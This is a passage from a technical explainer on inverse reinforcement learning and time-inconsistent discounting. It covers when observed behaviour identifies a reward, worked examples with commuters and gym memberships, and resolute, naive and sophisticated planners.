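The observer knows the left-hand side. This is therefore a system of linear equations, one for each state and action, in $2|S|$ unknown soft values. (The version printed by Cao and colleagues has $v_1$ in both expectations, which is a misprint.)

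The system never has a unique solution, because adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises $v_i$ by $c/(1-\gamma_i)$ and changes neither policy. Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if nothing else is free. Formally, whenever two functions $w_1$ and $w_2$ satisfy

$$w_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[w_1(s')] = w_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[w_2(s')] \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

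at least one of them must be constant. Rolland and colleagues show that the other is then constant too. For a value-distinguishing pair, either no reward function fits both policies or exactly one does, up to an added constant. The proof is short. The difference between any two solutions of the linear system satisfies the equation for $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the system determines $v_1$ up to a constant, and $v_1$ gives the reward.

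The agent in the two-state example has $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. Now add a short-sighted agent with the same reward and $\gamma = 0$. Its log-odds of staying equal the difference in immediate reward between staying and going, which the formula expresses through the patient agent's soft values:

$$\log\frac{\pi_2(\text{stay}|A)}{\pi_2(\text{go}|A)} = \log 4 + 0.9\,[v_1(B) - v_1(A)], \qquad \log\frac{\pi_2(\text{stay}|B)}{\pi_2(\text{go}|B)} = -0.9\,[v_1(B) - v_1(A)].$$

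If the short-sighted agent stays in A with probability 0.6, the first equation gives $v_1(B) - v_1(A) = -1.09$. With $v_1(A) = 0$, the rewards are −0.22 for staying in A, −0.63 for leaving A, −0.80 for staying in B and −1.78 for leaving B. Choosing another value for $v_1(A)$ adds a tenth of that value to all four rewards.

The observer can now use the second equation to test the assumptions. It implies that the short-sighted agent stays in B with probability 0.73. If that agent stays there only half the time, no shared reward explains both agents, so at least one of the observer's assumptions is false. The observer can't run this test with a single agent's policy, because some reward always fits it.

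Cao and colleagues repeated their simulation but gave the optimiser a second policy, optimal for the same reward at $\gamma = 0.25$ instead of 0.95. From all six starting points, the optimiser now recovered the true reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about a tenth the size of those with one policy.

### When a difference in patience is enough

If the two agents share an environment and differ only in $\gamma$, Rolland and colleagues show that the condition does not depend on what the two discount factors are. Suppose $w_1$ and $w_2$ satisfy the equation above. With the same transitions for both agents, it rearranges to

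$$w_1(s) - w_2(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_1 w_1(s') - \gamma_2 w_2(s')\big].$$

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the function $u = \gamma_1 w_1 - \gamma_2 w_2$ has the same expected next value under every action. If only constant functions have this property, $u$ is constant. Then $w_1 - w_2$ is constant as well, and so are $w_1$ and $w_2$. Conversely, if any non-constant function has this property, some of the reward remains undetermined.

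The commute fails this condition, because no action leads back home. Take the original rewards and $\lambda = 4$, and compare a patient commuter with $\gamma = 0.9$ to an impatient one with $\gamma = 0.5$. The patient commuter walks to the stop on 65 per cent of mornings and the impatient one on 71 per cent, because the cost of the bus or taxi comes later and counts for less. For each of them,

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(\text{walk})}{\pi(\text{cycle})} = R(\text{walk}) - R(\text{cycle}) + \gamma\,v(\text{stop}).$$

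The left-hand side is 2.53 for the patient commuter and 3.63 for the impatient one. Subtracting gives $0.4\,v(\text{stop}) = -1.10$, so $v(\text{stop}) = -2.75$. The observer can now calculate that the bus is worth exactly −4 and the taxi −8, and that walking is worth 5 more than cycling. But adding 100 to both walking and cycling would not change the commuter's choices, because the commuter makes exactly one choice at home every morning.

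Rolland and colleagues turned the definition into a computable test for pairs of agents that may also differ in their transitions. Let $T^i_a$ be agent $i$'s transition matrix under action $a$, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. For each action, the blocks $I - \gamma_1T^1_a$ and $I - \gamma_2T^2_a$ are placed side by side, and the results for all actions are stacked into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2|S| - 1$. In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares, both for two agents with different discount factors and for two agents with the same discount factor but different amounts of random drift in their movements.

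### Changes that stay hidden from every observer

The same condition can be stated geometrically. The potential-shaping terms, which leave a single agent's policy unchanged, form an $|S|$-dimensional subspace that depends on $\gamma$ and the transitions. A change to the reward leaves both agents' policies unchanged only if it lies in both agents' subspaces. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses this view for agents with different transitions, whose two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the subspaces have only the constants in common.

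Some changes lie in every such subspace. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the commuter cannot influence. Commuters may differ in how much they dislike rain, but each dislikes it equally however they travel. Adding any function of the weather to the reward adds the same expected amount to every plan, so it cannot affect a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that, when such a variable exists, no number of agents can identify the reward up to a constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each agent's environment.

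This gap does no harm as long as the agent still cannot control the weather. The rewards that fit two observed agents all predict correctly in a third environment if and only if observing an agent there would rule out none of them. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent, and each observed agent faced a different distribution of winds. Data from up to four agents kept narrowing the set of rewards, and further agents did not narrow it any more. The reward was still not identified, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under wind patterns that none of the observed agents had faced.

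### One agent with a deadline

Observing a single agent can be enough to identify the reward if the agent faces a known deadline and its reward does not change over time. With one step left, the agent considers only its immediate reward, as if $\gamma$ were zero. With two steps left, it also considers the next reward. Comparing its behaviour at different distances from the deadline therefore separates immediate rewards from future ones, much as comparing behaviour under two discount factors does.

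The second reward function in the earlier two-state table gives −0.22 for staying in A and −10.61 for leaving it. An agent with this reward starts in A and takes two steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no reward afterwards. It almost never leaves A on the last step, but it leaves 14 per cent of the time on the first. Staying is worth 10.39 more than leaving on the last step and 1.81 more on the first. This difference can only come from the discounted value of the next state, so B must be worth 9.53 more than A when one step remains. From this value difference and the last-step policy, the observer can recover the whole reward up to a constant.

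Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that this works in a class of deterministic environments. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and to any known reward at the deadline. Their theorem has two conditions. "Full access" at horizon $T$ means that the agent could be in any state at its last decision, so that the observer sees the last-step policy everywhere. "Full action rank" concerns the time the agent spends in each state. Every sequence of actions from the starting state gives a list of expected discounted visits, one number per state, and there must be as many linearly independent lists as states. Each list provides one equation for the last-step soft values:

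$$V_0(s_0) = \sum_s (\text{expected discounted visits to } s)\; v_{T-1}(s) + \text{a known quantity}.$$

If the agent has full access, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when it also has full action rank.

Their example has three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it must go to A, and from C it must go to B, so it can return to A in two or three steps. A general bound guarantees identification with a horizon equal to the product of the two loop lengths plus the greatest distance from the start, which here is $2 \times 3 + 1 = 7$. For instance, with $\gamma = 1$, three paths have linearly independent visit counts for A, B and C: ABABABA (4, 3, 0), ABACBAB (3, 3, 1) and ACBACBA (3, 2, 2).

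The bound is not tight here. Five decisions are enough, since ABABA, ABACB and ACBAC give the independent lists (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2). Four are too few because the possible paths are ABAB, ABAC and ACBA, and the last two give the same list.

A deadline of any length fails to identify the reward if the agent must alternate between two groups of states, because adding $c$ to every reward in one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every reward in the other changes the return of every path from a given start by the same amount. The method also fails if the reward can vary over time, because the soft value of each state can then be chosen freely at each step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, where the rewards can otherwise be changed only in situations that the agent meets with probability zero.

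### Assumptions about the reward

An observer with a single agent and no deadline can instead restrict the reward. One common restriction is that it depends only on the state. If $R(s,a) = R(s)$, the formula must give the same answer for every action, so for any two actions $a$ and $b$

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[v(s')|s,a] - \mathbb{E}[v(s')|s,b]\big).$$

The observed policy then gives differences in $v$ directly. As before, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if constants are the only functions whose expected next value the agent cannot influence. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is the same condition as for identifying a general reward from two discount factors.

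Unlike the general model, a model with a state-only reward can fail to fit an agent's choices. In the two-state example, the choices in A imply that $v(A)$ exceeds $v(B)$ by $\log 4/0.9 = 1.54$, while the even split in B implies that they are equal, so no state-only reward explains that agent. If the agent instead stayed in B with probability 0.2, a state-only reward would fit, with A worth 1.54 more per step than B. No state-only reward fits the commuter either, because the bus and the taxi both lead to work and the commuter would therefore use them equally often.

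Fu and colleagues gave a similar identification result in 2018, based on which states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent could move to either of them from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the two-state example, A and B are linked because the agent can reach both from A. Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not made the role of actions precise, and that on some readings linking all the states is not sufficient. If the agent has only one action and can drift from any state to any other, all states are linked, but there are no choices to learn from. The corrected version also requires that the agent's actions give it enough control. They do if transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as there are possible next states. Under either condition, a state-only reward is identifiable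 up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

Economists met the same ambiguity in models of repeated choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar and describes two normalisations that resolve it, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. A familiar way to normalise in economics is to fix the reward of one reference action at zero in every state. The formula for that action $a_0$ becomes

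$$v(s) = -\lambda\log\pi(a_0|s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')|s,a_0],$$

which has exactly one solution. But the answer depends heavily on the action chosen. In the two-state example, setting the reward for staying to zero makes leaving A worth −5.62 and leaving B worth 4.23. Setting the reward for going to zero makes staying worth 0.95 in A and 0.43 in B. Both fit the policy perfectly, so the data cannot show which zero is right.

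Prior knowledge can provide a better restriction. Rolland and colleagues studied a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With 400 states, identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 799, but data from two firms facing different volatility gave a rank of only 552. They then assumed the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment. This was enough to identify the three weights exactly, with no unknown constant left over, because no combination of the three features is constant. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a vaguer assumption, that the reward is sparse or has low rank as a matrix.

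### How much data this takes

So far the observer has known each policy exactly. With a finite record, a pair of agents can pass the rank test and still be of little use. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the answer depends on how well conditioned the linear system is, which they measure by the ratio of its largest singular value to its second smallest. (The smallest is always zero, because of the free constant.)

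In the commuter example, the problem is poorly conditioned when the discount factors are close, because the observer obtained $v(\text{stop})$ by dividing a difference in behaviour by the difference in discount factors. The true value of $v(\text{stop})$ is −2.75. With 1,000 mornings of data on each commuter, the standard error of its estimate is about 1 if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and about 38 if they are 0.9 and 0.89.

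Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the rank condition holds but the observed behaviour barely distinguishes a reward from its negation. An agent earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first environment its actions have no effect on where it goes, and in the second a single action in a single state changes the transition probabilities by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero, but when $\beta$ is small the observed behaviour is also close to optimal for the negated reward. In a new environment where the agent can choose whether to remain in the rewarded state, it stays 66 per cent of the time under the true reward and 36 per cent under the negated one. They therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with the angles between the two subspaces of hidden changes. Wider angles let the observer tolerate larger errors in the estimated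 policies.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for choosing which environments to observe the agent in. It first observes the agent in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. After $n$ rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the temperature is known. A wrong temperature adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the agent is under the assumed model.

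Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derived error rates for a single agent. Their method estimates the policy by maximum likelihood and then picks, from all the rewards that fit it, the one with the smallest mean square along the agent's usual path. If a model with a fixed number of parameters can represent the true policy, the squared error falls roughly as $1/N$ in the number of observations $N$. If the observer knows only that the soft action values are smooth functions of a continuous state, the squared error is of order

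$$N^{-2m/(2m+D)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $D$ is the dimension of the state and $m$ is roughly the number of derivatives. With $m = 2$, halving the typical error takes about 8 times as much data in 2 dimensions and 128 times as much in 10. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, for the easier problem in which the observer already knows the shaping term.

These rates describe convergence to a reward chosen by convention, which may not be the agent's. In the two-state example, the method converges to rewards of 0.34 for staying in A, −0.65 for leaving A, −0.17 for staying in B and −0.56 for leaving B. It converges to these same values whether the true penalty for entering B is 1.61 or 10.61.

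### Finding people who meet the conditions

The theorem about two agents requires them to want exactly the same things and differ only in patience or circumstances. Small differences in taste can cause large errors. Suppose the impatient commuter minds the walk more, with a reward of −2 instead of −1. An observer who attributes the whole difference in behaviour to patience calculates a bus reward of −1.5 for both commuters, when it is really −4. The error of 1 in the walking reward becomes an error of 2.5 in the bus reward because the observer divides by 0.4.

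The observer also needs to know both discount factors, and the theorem gives no help in finding them. If the impatient commuter's $\gamma$ is 0.5 but the observer believes it is 0.7, the calculated bus reward is −6.75. The commuters' choices fit either mistaken account perfectly, so more mornings of data would not expose the error. (Estimating an unknown discount factor along with the reward takes further assumptions.)

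Watching one person in changing circumstances is more promising. Rolland and colleagues suggest this for economics, where conditions shift constantly. If the person's reward stays fixed and they adapt to each change, the observer can treat them as a new agent in each period. The observer then doesn't need two people with identical tastes, and $\gamma$ can stay the same throughout, although the observer still has to know it.

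But the change must affect only where actions lead, not their average reward. A fare increase fails this requirement because it changes the reward for taking the bus. A less reliable timetable can fail it too, because it lowers the average reward of the ride for a commuter who minds lateness, as in the earlier late-bus example. The two periods then do not share a function $R(s,a)$, and the linear system mixes the change in reward with the change in where actions lead.

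A deadline removes the need to compare people or periods, and an experimenter can create one by running a game with a fixed number of rounds. The observer must then know what the final position is worth to the player. The observer plausibly knows this if points convert into money at a stated rate, but if the player also cares about impressing the experimenter, the observer has not measured the whole final reward. The player must also plan correctly from the first round to the last, with the same $\gamma$ at every step.

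## How an agent can plan when it does not discount exponentially

An exponential discounter never wants to change its plan unless it learns something new, but an agent with any other discount function can change its mind simply because time has passed. To model such an agent, we have to specify how it deals with these changes of mind, as well as what it wants and how noisy its choices are.

### Why only exponential discounting is time-consistent

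Suppose an agent can have a reward of $x$ at step $t$ or a reward of $y$ at step $t+1$. Today it prefers the later reward if $d(t+1)\,y > d(t)\,x$, which is the same as

$$\frac{y}{x} > \frac{d(t)}{d(t+1)}.$$

If the agent reconsiders after $n$ steps, both rewards are $n$ steps closer and the threshold is $d(t-n)/d(t-n+1)$. If the two thresholds differ, the agent changes its mind whenever $y/x$ lies between them. To rule this out for every pair of rewards, the ratio $d(t+1)/d(t)$ must be the same for all $t$. Calling that ratio $\gamma$ and using $d(0)=1$ gives $d(t)=\gamma^t$. Conversely, an exponential discounter never changes its mind, because the passage of $n$ steps divides all the remaining weights by $\gamma^n$, which does not change their ratios.

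*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) credits this result to Strotz (1955) and proves a more general version, in which the discount function can change as the agent ages. Such an agent is time-consistent if and only if the weights it uses at any later time are proportional to the ones it started with. The weights can have any shape, as long as they are tied to fixed dates. For example, someone can consistently care equally about every year until 2050 and not at all about later years. But if they always care about only the next ten years, they are inconsistent, because the cut-off moves as time passes. A hyperbolic discounter is inconsistent for the same reason, since the steep drop in weight between "now" and "one step from now" moves with the present.

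The general version matters for people because the way they discount may change as they age. Lattimore and Hutter argue in *General Time Consistent Discounting* that discount functions that change with age are the best model for many agents, particularly humans.

Non-exponential discounting also breaks the usual method of finding an optimal policy. Exponential weights multiply across intervals, so the weight on a two-step delay is the square of the weight on a one-step delay. With $d(t)=1/(1+t)$, the two-step weight is 1/3, but the square of the one-step weight is 1/4. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) attributes the failure of Bellman's principle of optimality to the loss of this property. Under this principle, the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached.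 The Bellman equation relies on the principle to define an action's value as the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state.

### The gym example

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem using an example in which an agent can buy a gym membership or go home. If it buys, it can then exercise or go home, and if it exercises, it enjoys the benefits one step later. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits and 0 for going home. The discount function is $d(t)=1/(1+t)$, so the first three weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

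| Plan | Value at the start | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | (no longer possible) |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy the benefits | −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 | −16 + 15 = −1 |

At the start, the agent's best plan is to buy the membership and exercise. Once it has bought the membership, it would rather go home. The rewards have not changed and the agent has learned nothing new, but the effort is now immediate instead of one step away. This doubles the weight on the effort from 1/2 to 1, while the weight on the benefits rises only from 1/3 to 1/2.

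The example also shows why the Bellman equation fails. At the start, the agent values exercising and enjoying the benefits at −8 + 10 = 2, but after buying, it values the same two steps at −1, and multiplying −1 by a positive discount factor cannot give 2.

An exponential discounter with these rewards would never buy a membership and then leave it unused. Buying is worthwhile only if $-1 - 16\gamma + 30\gamma^2 > 0$, which requires $\gamma$ above 0.59. Exercising after the purchase is worthwhile if $30\gamma > 16$, or $\gamma$ above 0.53, which holds whenever buying is worthwhile.

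### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

When an agent's initial preferences conflict with its later ones, "the best policy" has no single meaning. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent, all of which behave optimally in the ordinary sense if discounting is exponential.

A resolute agent sticks to the preferences it had at the start. After $n$ steps, it gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $d(n+t)$, the same weight it gave that reward at the start. After buying the membership, it still gives the effort a weight of 1/2 and the benefits a weight of 1/3, so it exercises. The weight it gives a reward depends only on the date the reward arrives, so the agent is time-consistent in Lattimore and Hutter's general sense.

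Few people can simply decide to be resolute. *Being serious about non-commitment*, a paper on planning economic growth under non-constant discounting, points out that the later decision-maker may be the same person or, for a government, whoever is then in office. Either will depart from the original plan unless the first decision-maker has found a way to commit them to it.

At every step, a naive agent works out the best plan by its current preferences, takes the first action, and then replans. It does not foresee that its preferences will change. In the gym example, it buys the membership because it intends to exercise, then replans and goes home.

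A sophisticated agent foresees its changes of mind and chooses the best action given what it will actually do later. It knows it would go home after buying, which makes buying worth −1, so it goes home straight away. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) calls this "consistent planning" and describes it as finding a strategy that none of the agent's future selves would want to deviate from. One of its examples is a smoker who can endure the difficulty of quitting at any time before death, or never quit and die painfully. A naive smoker keeps changing the date for quitting, while a sophisticated one looks for a date they will still accept when it arrives.

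| Agent | At the start | After buying | Outcome, valued at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys | Exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Buys | Goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Would go home | 0 |

The naive agent does worst here because it pays for something it never uses. The sophisticated agent avoids that loss but misses the gain of 1 from exercising, so at the start it would pay up to 1 for a device that forced it to exercise. The naive agent would pay nothing for the device because it already expects to exercise.

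Naive planning can fail much more badly. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take a reward once, and the reward grows while it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent values rewards at the current step and the next equally and ignores later ones. At every step it prefers to wait one more step for a larger reward, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with $\gamma = 0.9$ takes the reward of 3/4 at the third step.

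Lattimore and Hutter prove that a naive agent loses little, judged by its original preferences, if the weight it gives to each date changes only slightly as time passes. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function, for example, cannot cause this kind of procrastination.

### When these policies exist

Skalse and Abate show that all three kinds of policy exist in every episodic environment, whatever the discount function. None of the three agents needs to randomise. A naive or sophisticated agent can also follow a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, because it restarts discounting at every step and so has the same preferences each time it reaches a given state.

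A resolute agent's choice in a state may depend on the time. Suppose that in some state it can take a reward of 2 now or 3 one step later, with $d(t)=1/(1+t)$ as before. If the episode starts in that state, the options are worth 2 and 3/2, and the agent takes the 2. If it arrives there after two steps, the options are worth 2/3 and 3/4, and it waits for the 3. The other two agents take the 2 in both cases. Skalse and Abate use this example to prove that some environments have no stationary resolute policy.

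We can find a sophisticated policy by working backwards. In each state where every action ends the episode, we choose the action with the highest reward. We then move to the states one step further from the end. The agent's later behaviour is already settled, so we can calculate what each action leads to and choose the best one. Repeating this covers every state, because an episodic environment limits how many steps can remain.

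This method gives a single answer unless two actions tie. Ties hardly matter to an exponential discounter, because two continuations that are equally good when it reaches them were also equally good from any earlier point. This is not true for other agents. In Skalse and Abate's Crossroads example, the agent can stop at the first junction for a reward of 1/2, or go on to a second junction, where it can take a reward of 1 immediately or 2 one step later. At the second junction, both options are worth 1. From the first junction, taking the 1 is worth 1/2 and waiting for the 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent there cares how the tie is broken.

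As a result, the example has several sophisticated policies. Under one, the agent goes on at the first junction and waits at the second. Under another, it stops at the first junction and would take the 1 at the second. Both meet the definition, although going on has a different value under each. A policy that mixes the two equally at each junction does not meet it, because going on is then worth 7/12 and the agent still stops half the time for 1/2.

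Skalse and Abate settle this by convention, defining a canonical sophisticated policy that gives tied actions equal probability in every state. Working backwards then gives exactly one policy and one set of action values. In the Crossroads example, going on is worth 7/12. The convention makes the model well defined, but the theory does not imply that a person would break ties evenly.

### Why hyperbolic discounting needs episodes that end

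These results assume an episodic environment, which keeps hyperbolic values finite. Skalse and Abate prove that if any policy has a chance of never reaching a terminal state, some reward function gives that policy infinite value. The agent then has no basis for choosing between a reward of 1 per step forever and a reward of 2 per step forever, since both have infinite value.

The sum of the hyperbolic weights grows very slowly. With $d(t)=1/(1+t)$, the first million weights add up to only about 14.4, so the sum stays small over any realistic lifespan. But a model without an end date has to include all the weights, and their sum is infinite.

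Lattimore and Hutter describe two other ways to avoid an infinite sum. We can raise the hyperbolic function to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and changes the function's shape very little. Or we can keep the hyperbolic function and allow only environments in which expected rewards shrink fast enough. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting doesn't have this problem, because its weights add up to $1 + b\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is 14.3 when $b = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.95$.

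An agent can have more than one sophisticated policy even when every policy has a finite value. Lattimore and Hutter's growing-reward example has exactly two. One takes the reward at any odd-numbered step, and the other at any even-numbered step. Each is stable because an agent that expects its next self to take the reward prefers to wait, and an agent that expects its next self to wait takes the reward now. Neither policy involves a tie, so a tie-breaking rule cannot choose between them. We also cannot work backwards, because there is no last step to start from.

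A similar problem arises when episodes are certain to end but have no fixed maximum length. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, the agent can repeatedly take a small immediate reward, or stop and collect a large reward much later. Stopping now is worth about 3.3. Taking the small reward once more is worth about 4.1 if the agent will stop next time, but only about 3.0 if it will never stop. So neither always taking the small reward nor always stopping is sophisticated, and a sophisticated agent whose policy depends only on the current state has to randomise.

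A fixed maximum episode length rules out these cases but limits what the model can describe. No state can occur twice in an episode, because an agent that could return to a state once could keep returning. To model someone who decides every day whether to go to the gym, we would have to treat each day's decision as a separate state and specify a last day.

### Adding noise

To model noisy choices, Skalse and Abate apply the softmax rule to the action values of each kind of agent. Let $V^{\pi,n}(s)$ be the expected reward from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, with weight $d(n+t)$ on the reward $t$ steps later. The naive and sophisticated action values are

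$$Q^{N}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \max_\pi V^{\pi,1}(s')\big], \qquad Q^{S}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + V^{\pi_c,1}(s')\big],$$

where $\pi_c$ is the canonical sophisticated policy. The naive agent assumes that it will follow whichever plan looks best now, and the sophisticated agent assumes that it will follow $\pi_c$.

The resolute version also depends on the time $t$. Skalse and Abate define it as

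$$Q^{R}(s,t,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \max_\pi V^{\pi,t+1}(s')\big].$$

This formula correctly discounts later rewards from the start of the episode, but mistakenly gives the immediate reward a weight of 1 at every time. After the agent has bought the membership, the formula gives exercising a value of −16 + 10 = −6, so a resolute agent would go home. That contradicts Skalse and Abate's description of the resolute agent, which exercises. The AAAI conference version has the same formula as the preprint, and Skalse's thesis leaves hyperbolic discounting to future work.

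The immediate reward should have weight $d(t)$:

$$Q^{R}(s,t,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(t)\,R(s,a,s') + \max_\pi V^{\pi,t+1}(s')\big].$$

Exercising is then worth −8 + 10 = 2, so the agent exercises. Once we add noise, the correction also makes the agent's choices more random as the episode goes on, because all the action values shrink as $t$ grows. Under exponential discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$, the gaps between action values after ten steps are 35 per cent of their original size, which has the same effect as almost tripling the temperature. Dividing $Q^R$ by $d(t)$ prevents this without changing which action is best, and makes the noisy resolute agent match the Boltzmann-rational agent when discounting is exponential.

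The next table gives the choice probabilities in the gym example with $\lambda = 1$, using the corrected formula without this division.

| Agent | Buys | Exercises after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 73% | 88% |
| Naive | 73% | 27% |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 27% |

The noisy sophisticated agent foresees that its preferences will change but not that its later choices will be noisy. When it decides whether to buy, it assumes that it would certainly go home afterwards, so it values buying at −1. In fact it would exercise 27 per cent of the time, and each visit would add 2 to the value of the plan as judged from the start, so buying is worth −1 + 0.27 × 2 = −0.46. An agent that took its own noise into account would buy 39 per cent of the time instead of 27.

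The Boltzmann-rational agent makes the same kind of mistake about its later choices, but here the error can be more erratic. In the Crossroads example with $\lambda = 0.1$, suppose the delayed reward at the second junction is 2.01 instead of 2. The agent at the first junction assumes that it will certainly wait, values continuing at 0.67, and continues 85 per cent of the time. If the delayed reward is 1.99, it assumes that it will certainly take the 1, values continuing at 0.5, and continues half the time. In both cases, it actually waits about half the time at the second junction. An agent that knew this would continue about 70 per cent of the time in either case. Under this model, a tiny change in reward can therefore cause a large change in behaviour, which seems unlikely for a person.

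### How people discount

Skalse and Abate give preference reversals as an important reason to think hyperbolic discounting fits people well. Lattimore and Hutter cite a standard example from Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994). Many people say they would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day.

If people value money in proportion to its amount, no exponential discount function fits both choices, because the first requires a daily $\gamma$ above 0.909 and the second a daily $\gamma$ below it. A hyperbolic function fits both if $k$ is above 0.1 per day, as does a quasi-hyperbolic function with, for example, $b = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.999$.

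The two fits give very different weights to distant rewards. With $k = 0.1$ per day, a reward a year away has less than 3 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, while in the quasi-hyperbolic example it has 62 per cent. The reversal is good evidence against a constant discount rate, but we can learn little from it about what should replace that rate.

To observe a change of mind, the experimenter has to come back after 30 days and offer the choice again. If someone answers both questions on the same day, their answers show only that they are less impatient about distant delays. They could still be time-consistent if their discount weights were attached to calendar dates rather than to delays, as they might be for someone who needs cash today because the rent is due.

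Someone who doubts they will be paid can give the same answers without any present bias. Suppose they do not discount over a month but think that any delayed payment has a one-in-ten chance of never arriving, however long the delay. They value $110 tomorrow at $99, so they take $100 today. When both payments are a month away, the doubt applies equally to each, and they choose the $110.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea argue that hyperbolic-looking choices can also come from the difficulty of the task. For example, someone might really discount by 1 per cent a day but be unsure how to convert a delay into a value. For any delayed payment, they use 70 per cent of the correct weight plus 30 per cent of a default guess of one half. An immediate payment needs no conversion, so it keeps its full weight of 1.

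This person gives a weight of 0.84 to money tomorrow, 0.67 to money in 30 days and 0.66 to money in 31 days. They value $110 tomorrow at about $93, so they take the $100 today. When both payments are a month further away, they value the $110 at about $73 and the $100 at about $67, so they wait for the $110. An observer would see steep discounting at first and much flatter discounting later, although the person's underlying preferences are exponential. If the difficulty of the calculation causes this pattern, the pattern should weaken when the calculation is easier, and it should also appear in equally hard tasks that involve no waiting.

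These explanations have different consequences for learning what people value. If the gym-goer's change of mind reflects a real preference for comfort now, we have to decide whether the earlier or the later preference should count. If it comes from a miscalculation, the two preferences may not conflict, and the person might welcome a correction.

Even if people discount hyperbolically, we still have to choose which of the three agents best describes them, and Skalse and Abate leave that question open. Someone who keeps paying for a gym they never visit looks naive, while someone who pays to restrict their own later choices looks sophisticated, and the same person could do both.

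## Rewards that time-inconsistent agents leave indistinguishable

An exponential discounter's choices, if noisy in a known way, determine its reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for noisy naive and sophisticated agents with any discount function, provided episodes have a maximum length. The usual shaping formula does not preserve these agents' behaviour, so Skalse and Abate define shaping by its effect on action values.

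### Shaping as a shift in action values

Under exponential discounting, shaping with a potential $\Phi$ lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. Skalse and Abate take this effect as their definition. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ differ by naive potential shaping if some function $\Phi$ of states satisfies

$$Q_2^N(s,a) = Q_1^N(s,a) - \Phi(s) \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

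They differ by sophisticated potential shaping if the same holds for $Q^S$. Both kinds of action value use the agent's discount function and its assumptions about what it will do later.

Two sets of action values give the same softmax probabilities exactly when they differ in each state $s$ by a constant $\Phi(s)$ that is the same for every action. A noisy naive agent's policy therefore determines its reward up to naive potential shaping, and a noisy sophisticated agent's policy does so up to sophisticated potential shaping. Both theorems assume that the temperature and the discount function are known.

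On their own, these theorems give little information, because they restate the condition for equal behaviour under a new name. They would hold even if no two rewards differed by naive shaping with a non-zero potential, in which case choices would identify each action's average reward exactly. A third theorem rules this out by showing that for every reward and every function $\Phi$, there is a second reward that differs from the first by naive shaping with $\Phi$, and another that differs from it by sophisticated shaping with $\Phi$.

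The new definitions also cover redistribution over next states. Under exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate's definition of shaping is equivalent to the usual formula only after averaging rewards over next states, although they remark that the two are equivalent. The two commuters in the late-bus example have identical action values, so their rewards differ by shaping with $\Phi = 0$ under the new definition, but the usual formula does not turn one reward into the other.

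### Building a rival reward

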